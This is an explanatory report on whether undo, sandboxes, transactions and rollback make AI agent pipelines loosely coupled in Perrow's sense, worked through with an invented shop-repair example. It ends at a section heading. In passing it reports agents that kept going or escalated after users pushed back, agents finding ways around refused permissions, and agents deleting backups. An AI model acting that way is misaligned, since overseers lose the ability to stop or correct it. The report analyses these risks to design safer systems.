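# Whether undo, sandboxes and rollback make software agent pipelines loosely coupled

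## Tight coupling, and how an agent pipeline works

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory rests on two properties. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, a fixed sequence of steps and no room for delay, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have an accident sooner or later.

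Software agents are a recent candidate for Perrow's list. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which other programs to run, and companies now chain agents together to write code, change databases and deal with customers. *EAIR* (2026), a study of the risks that arise when several agents work together inside a company, lists normal accidents among the precursors of its risk categories. Programmers, however, can recover from errors in ways a reactor crew can't. They can restore last week's code, cancel a half-finished database change, or try something on a copy first. If these methods also work for agents, a chain of agents could be complex without being tightly coupled, and Perrow's pessimism would not apply.

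### Perrow's two variables

Perrow summarized the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Every part of a system can fail: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and spare parts. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody planned for and defeat these safeguards. The Three Mile Island accident involved four such failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but together the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

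Perrow calls this a system accident. Component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences are easy to follow, are far more common. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle or the Exxon Valdez as system accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes.

In a complex system, the parts sit close together and share connections, so one fault can hit several of them at once. The system has feedback loops and interacting controls, and its operators work from indirect information and a limited understanding. A chemical plant that uses the waste heat of one process to warm another is complex in this sense. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

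For coupling, Perrow's table has six contrasts.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Order | The sequence never varies | Steps can change places |
| Method | Only one way to reach the goal | Other ways exist |
| Resources | Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is possible |
| Buffers and redundancies | Only those that designers put in deliberately | Some happen to be at hand |
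| Substitutions | Few, and planned in advance | Some happen to be at hand |

Perrow then places real systems on a chart, with complexity running from left to right and coupling from bottom to top. A nuclear plant is in the upper right corner, complex and tightly coupled. A dam is just as tightly coupled but linear. When part of it gives way, the engineers understand what is happening but cannot isolate the failure, so it brings down other parts. A university is in the lower right, complex and loosely coupled. Someone can stand in for an absent teacher or dean, students can take courses in many orders, and there are several ways to master the material. Perrow also mentions the chance to "retract or delay a mistaken decision".

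The case for calling agent pipelines loosely coupled depends on that phrase. The table has a row for delay but none for retraction, and one can object that undoing a mistake is different from having slack. Still, Perrow included retraction in what makes a university loosely coupled.

He also thought coupling could change. He writes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. After the year-2000 computer bug caused many small failures that stayed isolated, he added that systems that are tightly coupled internally may be only loosely coupled to each other. This second point matters for agents because much of their work involves systems that other organisations run.

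### A shop's agents fix a pricing bug

An agent acts through tool calls, each a single request to a program or service to read or change something. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software, the model can find and choose among the available tools itself. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents how its own agents work. The model receives a task and the definitions of its tools, then answers with text or requests one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs those calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Developers can add checks that block or alter a call before it runs.

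An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which one or more agents make such calls and pass their results on. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* recommends agents for work whose exact steps nobody can fix in advance, and warns that the usual debugging methods often fall short when the core logic runs inside a neural network. This fits Perrow's "limited understanding" well. It is therefore easy to accept that agent pipelines are complex, and the open question is how tightly coupled they are.

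Suppose a bug in an online shop's pricing code has written wrong prices into the database, and for a day the shop has overcharged several hundred customers. The shop's agents fix the problem in six steps.

An agent first edits the pricing code in the repository where the shop stores its program code. Version control software, usually Git, records each saved version, and anyone with access can compare versions or return to an earlier one. The edit is an effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own memory. Restoring the earlier version is a rollback, meaning the return of a system to an earlier recorded state.

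While it edits, this agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controlled setting that usually keeps a program away from the file system or the network. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code. This sandbox applies limits set in advance instead of asking the user to approve each command. A sandbox limits what a mistake can affect but does not reverse anything, and the shop has to leave an opening in it for every outside service that an agent needs.

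Next, an agent tries the fix in a staging environment, a copy of the live system. If the new code crashes there, no customer notices, provided the copy isn't connected to real payment cards or mailboxes.

In the third step an agent deletes the wrong price records from the live database. Databases handle such changes in transactions, which are groups of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect behind. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then make a binding deal. The equivalent of that deal in a database is the commit, when a transaction's effects become final and visible to others. According to the *Transactions* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a common database program, other users see none of a transaction's changes until the command COMMIT publishes them all at once. Until then, the command ROLLBACK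 cancels them. Git users also call a saved version a commit, but that version can stay private, and easy to discard, until someone publishes it.

By default, PostgreSQL wraps each statement in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, unless someone opens a transaction explicitly. An agent that sends a single delete command therefore can't roll it back once it succeeds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, saw the same behaviour in a tool that agents use to change SQLite databases. Each update was committed before the tool returned, so there was no open transaction for a later ROLLBACK to undo.

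The remaining steps all affect people outside the company. One agent deploys the fix by replacing the code on the live site, and customers start to buy at the corrected prices. Another agent asks the payment company to refund the overcharged customers by card. The last agent emails those customers an apology and the amount of the refund.

Rolling back the agents' memory changes none of this. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from what it has done to the world. The software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly undo changes to the world. If the refund agent's context were cut back to a point before the refunds, the agent would have no memory of them, but the customers would still have the money.

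### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

Actions differ in how fully they can be undone. An action is restorable if someone saved the earlier state and can put it back exactly, before anyone outside has seen or used the change. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a further action can offset it with a known loss of time, money or other resources. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or offset the consequence.

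Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program that acted must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The code edit in the shop meets all three conditions. In their tests, reversing an ordinary Git commit restored the branch and files exactly, but the same procedure lost information when a merge of two versions was still pending.

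The second condition is strict. If only the database administrator can restore the price records, Waghmare and Sufi class the deletion as "hard to recover" rather than restorable, along with changes to access rights and to the availability of a service. A split into three classes lacks this category, so the deletion counts as restorable as long as a copy exists. But the shop still has to wait for the administrator, and in Perrow's terms it matters a good deal whether the rest of the pipeline has to wait too.

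Card payments are an example of the compensable class. A shop cannot erase an overcharge, but it can refund the difference, and it knows how much that will cost. A mistaken refund is harder to offset, because the shop has to charge the card again or ask for the money back, and the customer may refuse. Zhai and colleagues list settled financial transactions as irreversible, and so does *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that operate graphical programs. So a payment is compensable only while someone has a known way to offset it.

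The sources disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi count deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers still know what it said. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) treat email the same way in *Atomix*, a system that controls when agents' effects become final. In their example, an agent books a trip with a refundable flight hold and a hotel that charges a cancellation fee, but nothing can recall the confirmation email. Zhai and colleagues, however, class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* classes an erroneous notification the same way.

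Specifying what was wrong with the email resolves most of this disagreement. A second message repairs nearly all the damage if the shop told a customer to expect €12 when the refund was €21, but it won't help if the shop sent one customer's order history to another. The strict class is the safer default for an agent because it has to choose a class before it knows what kind of mistake it is making.

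| Step in the shop | Effect | What could put a mistake right | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | A changed file in the repository | The earlier version in Git | Restorable |
| Test in staging | Changes to a copy of the shop | A fresh copy | Restorable |
| Delete wrong price records | Missing rows in the live database | A saved copy of the rows | Restorable with a copy and before others use the changed data; irreversible if the only copy is gone |
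| Deploy the fix | New code on the live site | The earlier release, though orders placed meanwhile stand | Restorable until customers use it, then compensable at best |
| Refund by card | Money leaves the shop | A new charge, or a request to the customer | Compensable while such a remedy exists |
| Email customers | Customers know what it says | A correction, for some errors | Irreversible if it discloses something |

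### The claim, and what would count against it

This report tests the claim that version control, transactions, staging environments and sandboxes make agent pipelines loosely coupled. That would mean a mistake in one step usually stays there long enough for a person or program to notice and reverse it before it causes failures elsewhere.

In the shop, an agent needs the records of the wrong prices to work out each refund, since they show what each customer paid. If the deleting agent removes them first, the refund agent finds gaps, falls back on current prices and calculates wrong amounts, which the email agent then reports to several hundred people. Each agent has done its own task, but the order in which they ran causes the failure, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. Someone with a saved copy can restore the records in a minute, but that doesn't bring back the money or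 the emails already sent.

For the same reason, a large share of restorable steps would not show that a pipeline is loosely coupled. Zhai and colleagues measure a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that only read or can be exactly undone. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The ratio is a useful first measure, but it doesn't account for how often an agent calls each tool or how much harm each can do. A pipeline with nineteen restorable tools and one that sends email scores 0.95, yet an error made with any of the nineteen can still be sent out by email.

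The claim would be weaker if rollback failed in controlled tests, or restored the old state only by destroying work that someone else had done since. It would also be weaker if agents in ordinary use often took compensable or irreversible actions, or if nobody could reliably tell in advance which actions those were. The strongest evidence against it would be accident reports of agents deleting the backups along with the data, or of effects reaching customers and other companies before anyone noticed the mistake. The claim would be stronger if errors mostly stopped at the staging copy or the repository, and if gating, which means holding back the few outward steps until someone has checked the earlier ones, were enough to contain the rest. The answer may also differ from step to step, since a pipeline can be loosely coupled up to the deployment and tightly coupled from there on.

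## Whether being able to undo a mistake counts as loose coupling

Perrow's table has no row for undoing an action, so whether undo loosens an agent pipeline's coupling depends on how it affects the six contrasts he lists. Ordinary software practice offers some way to loosen coupling on each of them.

| Contrast | What software offers | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Effects that wait: an unmerged branch, an open transaction, a queue of unsent emails | After the commit there is nothing left to hold back |
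| Order | Branches that agents can work on at the same time and merge in either order | One step needs data that another step removes |
| Method | Retries, and a choice between tools | A repeated payment request can pay twice |
| Resources | Cheap copies and rented servers | People who can review the work are scarce |
| Buffers and redundancies | Saved versions, backups, staging copies | Somebody must have set them up beforehand |
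| Substitutions | Another server, agent or language model | A substitute built on the same model may share its faults |

The row on time supports the claim most strongly. A reactor core keeps producing heat while its operators think. An unmerged Git branch (a separate line of saved versions) or an email in an outgoing queue stays unchanged for a month if nobody touches it. An open database transaction can't be left open that long, because it can block other programs that need the same data.

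Branches also make the order of some work more flexible. One agent can correct the shop's pricing code while another rewrites the refund page, and it rarely matters which branch the shop merges first. But the shop still has to work out the refunds before it deletes the old prices.

A retry repeats the same method. It helps when a server was briefly busy, but a retried payment needs an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the payment company recognise a repeat and act only once. An agent comes closer to Perrow's alternative methods when it picks a different tool after the first one fails. However, an agent that can find another way to finish a task may also find a way around a refused permission.

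Among resources, a copy of a database is far cheaper than a spare reactor pump, but people who can judge whether several hundred refunds are correct are harder to find. Still, on these four rows a pipeline looks loosely coupled as long as its effects stay private.

### Buffers that somebody planned

The rows on buffers and substitutions in Perrow's table count against the claim that undo makes a pipeline loosely coupled. Perrow treats buffers as a sign of tight coupling when they exist only because designers planned them, and version control, backups and staging environments are all planned. Read literally, the table classes a pipeline with excellent rollback as tightly coupled, along with a nuclear plant that has excellent emergency cooling.

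Designers plan buffers for the failures they can imagine, but a system accident is a failure that nobody imagined. A university, by contrast, can replace a teacher who is ill, on strike or in jail without having planned for any of these.

But Perrow accepted that planned slack can count as loose coupling. In his own example, air traffic control, deliberate separation rules loosened the system. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that complex systems become loosely coupled "by design or just through adaptive evolution". He also recommends decoupling as a policy and sees no engineering reason, for instance, to keep spent fuel pools on top of nuclear plants.

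*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains how air traffic control reduces coupling. Controllers work in sectors and flight phases that don't interact, and they hand aircraft over only at limited and controlled points. They also keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. In September 1991 the New York control centre lost contact with every pilot under its control. The pilots tried other frequencies until they reached a working centre, which told them to divert, according to a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008). Airlines cancelled more than 400 flights, but no aircraft crashed.

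Separation works whatever caused the mistake, which may be why it resembles the fortuitous buffers of a university. Some recovery tools also work regardless of the cause. Git can return the pricing code to yesterday's version whether the agent misread its task, lost its connection or followed a malicious instruction. A script that refunds overcharged customers handles only overcharging, so it is closer to the planned buffers of a reactor.

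Perrow's later work on software also treats coupling as something designers can change. In the published version of the article, Perrow (2011) contrasts integrated programs with modular ones, whose parts depend heavily on others in the same module but little on those in other modules. Integrated design is often cheaper and faster, but it makes tight coupling necessary, whereas modularity "promotes loose coupling, so that errors do not interact and cascade". He relies on studies by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component affects others and found that changes spread less in open-source programs than in comparable proprietary ones. Mozilla's developers loosened its coupling by rewriting it to reduce its complexity, which made it more modular than Linux.

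An agent can remove the loose coupling that separate modules provide. The shop's code repository, database, payment account and mail server are separate modules with narrow connections between them. An agent that holds passwords for all four connects them, and its errors can pass from one to the next. Perrow worried about a similar connection in 2011, when companies were linking reliable industrial control systems to office software full of bugs.

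Separation also gives controllers time before anything goes wrong, whereas rolling back to a saved version only shortens the repair, which is of little use if the damage has already spread. This difference matters more than who planned the separation.

### A model of detection time

The inequality below expresses this difference. It is this reference's own simplification, and it ignores costs, partial repairs and the chance that the undo itself fails. Let D be the time from an error until a person or program detects it, and U the time from detection until the earlier state is back. Let E be the time from the error until someone outside the boundary sees or uses the effect, where the boundary encloses everything the rollback can reach. The pipeline contains the error if

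D + U < E.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Error | Detection (D) | Undo (U) | Exposure (E) | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula on a code branch | 20 min, by automated tests | 1 min | 24 h, at the next deployment | Yes |
| Rows deleted from the live database | 30 min, by a scheduled check | 45 min, by the administrator | 2 min, when a customer opens the page | No |
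| Wrong amount in an email | 40 min, when a customer complains | Impossible | A few seconds | No |
| The same deletion, held for 2 hours | 30 min, by the same check | 1 min | 2 h | Yes |
| The same email, held for 1 hour | 20 min, by comparison with payment records | 1 min | 1 h | Yes |

Better monitoring would not save the live database. Even if the shop noticed the deletion instantly, the administrator would need 45 minutes to undo it, and the first customer would arrive after two minutes. The email also fails because the warning comes from a customer who has already read it. Whenever outsiders are the first to notice an error, D cannot be shorter than E.

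Gating changes E. In the fourth row, the agent only marks database rows for deletion, and the database removes them two hours later. In the fifth, the email waits in a queue for an hour. The delay also shortens U, because cancelling an action is easier than repairing its effects. But a gate doesn't detect mistakes by itself. Customers can't complain about an email they haven't received, so the shop needs its own check that finishes within the hour, or the wrong email will still go out when the hour ends.

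Other agents can be outsiders too. Suppose the refund agent reads the price table ten seconds after the deletion. If the boundary includes the refund agent, the rollback must also reverse whatever that agent did with the missing entries. Otherwise, E is ten seconds. Speed makes this harder. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that a model with the same error rate as a person but faster output makes more errors in less time.

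*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) provides some evidence on the three quantities by classifying 695 incidents of failed interaction between people and agents. In 152 of them the failure went undetected, which corresponds to a long D. In 60, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, so E was too short. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed, and in 25 of these the agent carried on or escalated although the user pushed back. The collection contains only failures and extends well beyond software work, so it can't show how often people catch an error in time. It does suggest that slow detection is a more common problem than a lack of time to act, and rollback doesn't speed up detection.

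*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in an agent system in daily use, found that faults took longer to detect the further they lay from anyone who could observe them. The study covers a single system with one pair of operators, but the pattern is plausible for any long chain. For example, a wrong price in step three may go unnoticed until somebody reads an email in step six.

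### Recovery machinery as a cause of accidents

Undo might loosen coupling and still make accidents more likely by adding complexity, the second variable in Perrow's theory. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that typical precautions add to complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow's 2008 draft has examples closer to rollback. In one, a Mars orbiter had worked for more than nine years when engineers uploaded new software with a coding error, which stopped its solar panels from turning towards the sun. A safety device put the spacecraft into safe mode, a known state the designers had prepared, from which the engineers should have been able to recover it. That state was wrong for the circumstances because it happened to leave the radiators pointing at the sun. The battery overheated and failed, and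 the orbiter was lost for good.

In February 2007 the computer that reported the Dow Jones average froze during a sharp fall in share prices and repeated the same figure for an hour. Technicians switched to a backup, whose figure was 200 points lower. Traders saw the market drop 200 points in a minute and panicked. The switch did harm because people outside the system had been relying on the frozen figure. A rollback can do similar harm if it changes a shop's prices after customers have ordered.

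The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. He described three ways this could happen, all of which have equivalents in a pipeline. A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once, as when one password opens both the live database and its backups. Social shirking means that each guard relies on the others, as two people who approve the same refunds may do. Overcompensation means taking more risks because the safeguards are there. Leveson and colleagues see this in the Challenger disaster, where confidence in a second seal helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. Similarly, a shop that trusts its rollback may let agents delete things it would once have asked a person about. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*,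 thinks the problem arises whenever someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

Redundancy is also less reliable than the usual calculation implies. In that calculation, given in *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a part and its backup that each fail with a probability of 0.0001 over some period both fail with a probability of 0.00000001. This holds only if the failures are independent. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Control passed to an identical computer, which shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later. If one agent checks another agent's refunds using the same language model, their errors may not be independent either.

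Downer describes two further weaknesses. The first is that a standby part can fail unnoticed because nobody uses it, which is why American regulators criticised the reserve slide in the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995. The same can happen to a data backup that nobody has tried to restore. The second is that something has to decide when to switch to the standby. Engineers can't give this mechanism a backup without adding another mechanism to manage that backup, so the system always depends on some part that has no backup.

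*When Errors Become Narratives* describes such interactions in an agent system. After five incidents in one week, the system's operators asked whether it had become too complex. They found that every failing part was simple and correct by itself, and that each incident came from a combination. In one, an audit tool, itself a safeguard, was running live instead of as a trial, with synchronisation switched on, when it encountered an entry in a format it didn't expect. The system's 4,286 tests covered only the combinations that someone had thought of.

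High reliability theory is the best-known reply to his pessimism. Its founders, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that ran dangerous technology for years with few accidents. *Organizing for Reliability*, an account of that research, credits much of their record to mindset and culture, and denies that redundancy or mechanical control alone explains it. Such organisations are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, and willing to defer to whoever has the relevant experience. For the shop, this would mean rehearsing restores, investigating near misses, and letting the person who knows the database stop a deployment.

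Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert an aircraft, and the high reliability researchers reported that the staff knew almost all the technical details of their work. Nobody knows that much about a language model, so these successes are weak evidence that good habits would keep a complex pipeline safe. If anything, they support Perrow, since the systems with good records had plenty of slack.

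The habits also weaken over time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, retell an attempt to reconcile the two theories by applying them to different periods in an organisation's life. An organisation starts out careful, and high reliability theory describes it well. Years without accidents then lead to what Scott Snook called practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". When an emergency demands close coordination, people are no longer ready for it, and Perrow's theory applies. The same drift could easily happen at an approval gate. After six months of correct refund emails, a reviewer may approve the queue without reading it, and mistakes would then get through despite the hour's delay.

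I find the more useful reply in what Dulac and colleagues say about alternatives.

They agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but they think he was wrong to treat it as the only remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts from each other or add interlocks, and these measures often make a system simpler. Recovery tools differ in how much complexity they add. Taking the delete permission away from an agent removes a connection, and Git adds little that a software team didn't already have. A controller that records every tool call and reverses the calls across four outside services adds a lot. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar view with a mathematical model of a fleet of coding agents. In the model, staged releases, automated rollback and human review help contain harm, but a single poisoned software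 package still spreads through the whole fleet if shared passwords let each compromised agent reach, on average, more than one other. The paper proposes removing the destructive permission or limiting which agents hold it. The model's parameters are illustrative, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't measure anything.

### What the word coupling covers

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "coupling" itself. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow's chart of systems predicts accidents badly. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in its dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is low on the chart but has a terrible accident history. They also quote a footnote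 in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred a system's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents.

The same circularity is a risk with agents if a pipeline is called loosely coupled because nothing has gone wrong yet, or tightly coupled because an agent once deleted a database. Leveson and colleagues recommend judging each system by its design features instead. The main merit of the inequality is that a company can estimate D, U and E for each step before any accident.

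But the inequality covers only coupling in time, which engineers distinguish from coupling through data, control or structure. Holding the refund emails for an hour loosens the shop's pipeline in time, but the refund agent still depends on the old price records. A separate copy of the records would change that. Without further detail, "loosely coupled" could describe either change.

*Accidents, Normal* cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who found a way to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and whose results supported Perrow's theory. So the concepts can be measured, although a scale for refineries may not fit software.

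*What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of vulnerable components in construction software, follows the organisation theorists Douglas Orton and Karl Weick's advice to specify which elements are coupled and by what mechanism. Construction firms have loose ties to one another, but their programs depend on the same underlying code. A weakness in that code therefore affects all of them, and their loose ties are likely to slow a joint repair. This qualifies Perrow's remark, after the year-2000 bug, that separate systems may be only loosely coupled to each other. Two shops with no dealings with each other can run their agents on the same language model and make the same mistake at the same time. Each can roll back its own database but cannot correct the model.

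### Applications of the theory to AI

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI systems of their day on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems passed the output of one model to another. Agent pipelines now do this. Bianchi and colleagues expected future systems to be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. For a language model that controls a self-driving car, they propose a confirmation screen that asks the user before the car performs an operation, which they write "would reduce coupling". Somebody has to design that screen in, so they side with the view that planned slack counts as loose coupling. They still conclude that a normal accident with AI is only a matter of time.

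*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that control all of their own agents, which is the most favourable case for rollback, and still warns that a collection of safe agents may be unsafe together. One agent's unreliable output can spread through the network. Agents can also reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently, and those built on similar models can fail on the same input. The report recommends staged testing that exposes the system to possible harm gradually, starting with simulations. A staging environment serves this purpose, but it can't reveal interactions that occur only in the live system.

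*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, so that bad patterns spread faster among them. Similarity isn't one of Perrow's six contrasts, and undo doesn't reduce it, but using a different model for the checking agent might.

Legal scholarship has taken up a more basic requirement, the ability to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Perrow and reports that in four of five documented harms nothing stopped the system. It recommends a non-digital way to stop an agent on the spot, independent of the agent, but notes that this protects only against hazards that such an intervention can interrupt. The time to undo, U, therefore has to include the time to stop the agent, because restoring the price table achieves nothing if the agent is still running and deletes the rows again.

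*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of design. It proposes system-level sandboxes, monitoring and fault logging so that certain failures become impossible or end in a safe abort. But it also lists workflows that finish in inconsistent or "un-revertable" states among the problems its design has to address.

None of these works measures how tightly coupled a working agent pipeline is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. For the shop, that account would list which agent reads what another has written, how soon, and who outside the company sees the result.

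## What transaction theory says can be undone

Database researchers developed transaction theory for banks and airlines, where many programs change the same records at once. The theory is largely about which programs read what another program has written, and how soon. Under its rules, whether a system can undo an action depends heavily on which programs have already read the result.

### Actions a database can take back

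Gray sorts the actions in a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions are ordinary database changes, which the system must be able to undo if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as a cash machine paying out money or an aeroplane moving its wing flaps, cannot be undone.

Gray also counts the commit as a real action. Once the deletion of the shop's price records has committed, the shop can restore them only by inserting them again in a new transaction, which requires that it still have a copy.

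The database uses a log to undo protected actions. Whenever a program changes a value, the database records the old value and the new one, and to undo the transaction it works back through these records. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth. Theseus retraced his steps, but the Minotaur he had killed stayed dead because it "was not a protected object". A crash can interrupt an undo, so the database checks version numbers and skips whatever it has already restored.

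Real actions have to wait until the transaction commits. Before then, the transaction only records in the log what it intends to do. If a crash interrupts the deferred actions, the system goes through the list again and uses their sequence numbers to discard repeats. A queue of unsent emails can work the same way, with sending gated on the commit.

Even a protected action is hard to undo once someone else has changed the same data. Suppose the shop has ten mugs in stock. One agent reserves two, which leaves eight, and another sells one, which leaves seven. If the first agent's reservation fails and the database restores the old value of ten, the stock count no longer reflects the sale. If the log records the reservation as "minus two" instead, undoing it adds two, giving the correct count of nine. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Two agents'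 edits to the same product description usually don't. Gray wrote that nobody knew how widely this method would apply.

### Tasks too long for one transaction

In principle, the shop could avoid such conflicts by running its whole repair as one transaction and locking each record the agents use until the repair ends. But Gray had in mind transactions that lasted a second or two. Longer ones cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions wait for each other and the system has to cancel one. Gray estimated that deadlocks increase with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction ten times as large would cause 10,000 times as many. An agent that works for forty minutes therefore can't keep the shop's price table locked the whole time.

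Actions are also harder to undo when they involve other companies. Gray describes a human travel agent who books flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer, who then cancels the trip. The customer sees one transaction, but each booking was a complete transaction for the company that took it, so the travel agent can cancel it only through a new transaction with that company. Gray admits that the transaction concept "crumbles" in this case. He proposes that each booking return the name and details of the transaction that would cancel it, so that the travel agent's system can keep them in its log. If nothing else works, this compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

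### Sagas and their compensations

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned this approach into a general method in 1987 and called it the saga. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, define it formally. A saga splits a long task into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each of them except the last has a compensating transaction, CT₁, CT₂ and so on. If everything succeeds, the system runs

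T₁ T₂ … Tₙ.

If the saga fails after step k, it runs

T₁ T₂ … Tₖ CTₖ CTₖ₋₁ … CT₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a customer account and then placed an order under it, it should cancel the order before removing the account.

Each step of a saga commits as soon as it finishes, so no lock lasts longer than one step. But other programs can then read and use the results of a saga that later fails. A compensation therefore undoes a step's intended effect, without necessarily restoring the state that existed before it. Gray notes that accountants do the same, never erasing a wrong entry but adding another to correct it.

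The last step of a saga needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits. A saga can therefore include one irreversible action, provided it comes last. The shop does send its emails last, but each of the several hundred emails is a separate irreversible action, and any of them can fail after others have gone out.

A compensation can fail too. The formal definition requires the compensations of a failed saga to commit. A shop can reasonably require this of its own database, but an outside company has no such obligation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail in its own ways. A hotel may refuse a late cancellation, or a customer may have closed the card that the shop wants to charge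 again. If CT₃ fails, the recovery stops partway, and CT₂ and CT₁ may have to wait until a person fixes the problem. In Perrow's terms, the recovery is itself a fixed sequence with few substitutes.

### Cascading rollback

A saga's steps are visible before it ends, so another agent may use a result that the saga later withdraws. Suppose the refund agent fills a table with amounts, the email agent drafts messages from it, and a third agent copies the drafts into the customer service notes. If the amounts were wrong, undoing the mistake means restoring the table and deleting both the drafts and the notes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls this cascading aborts and warns that it can force "uncontrollably many transactions" to abort. Worse, a transaction that has already committed can't abort at all. Databases prevent the problem by hiding changes until they commit,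 a protection that sagas give up.

Programs that share no database but send each other messages face the same difficulty. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that if a sender returns to a state before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a state before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending.

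One failure can undo all of two agents' work, even if both have saved their state. Suppose a refund agent and an email agent both start at 10:00. The email agent saves its state at 10:10 and the refund agent at 10:20. The refund agent sends the email agent messages at 10:05 and 10:25, and the email agent sends one back at 10:15. At 10:30 the refund agent crashes and returns to its 10:20 state. This cancels the 10:25 message, so the email agent has to return to its 10:10 state. That cancels the 10:15 message, so the refund agent has to return to 10:00. That cancels the 10:05 message, so the email agent has to return to 10:00 as well.

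Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect. Programs can avoid it by saving their states together, at points where all their records agree. They can also log the events that influenced them and replay those events after a crash. Replay relies on a program doing the same thing again when given the same inputs. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so the log would also have to contain its answers.

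The survey also covers only programs that stop when they fail. An agent that miscalculates a refund keeps working, and by the time anyone notices, its latest saved states may all contain the error. Someone then has to find what the error affected. Gray mentions an early design that recorded every dependency between transactions so that a correction could reach every dependent transaction, but he reports a finding that these records grow exponentially. Tracing is even harder with agents, because anything in an agent's context might have affected what it wrote.

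### Output that has already left

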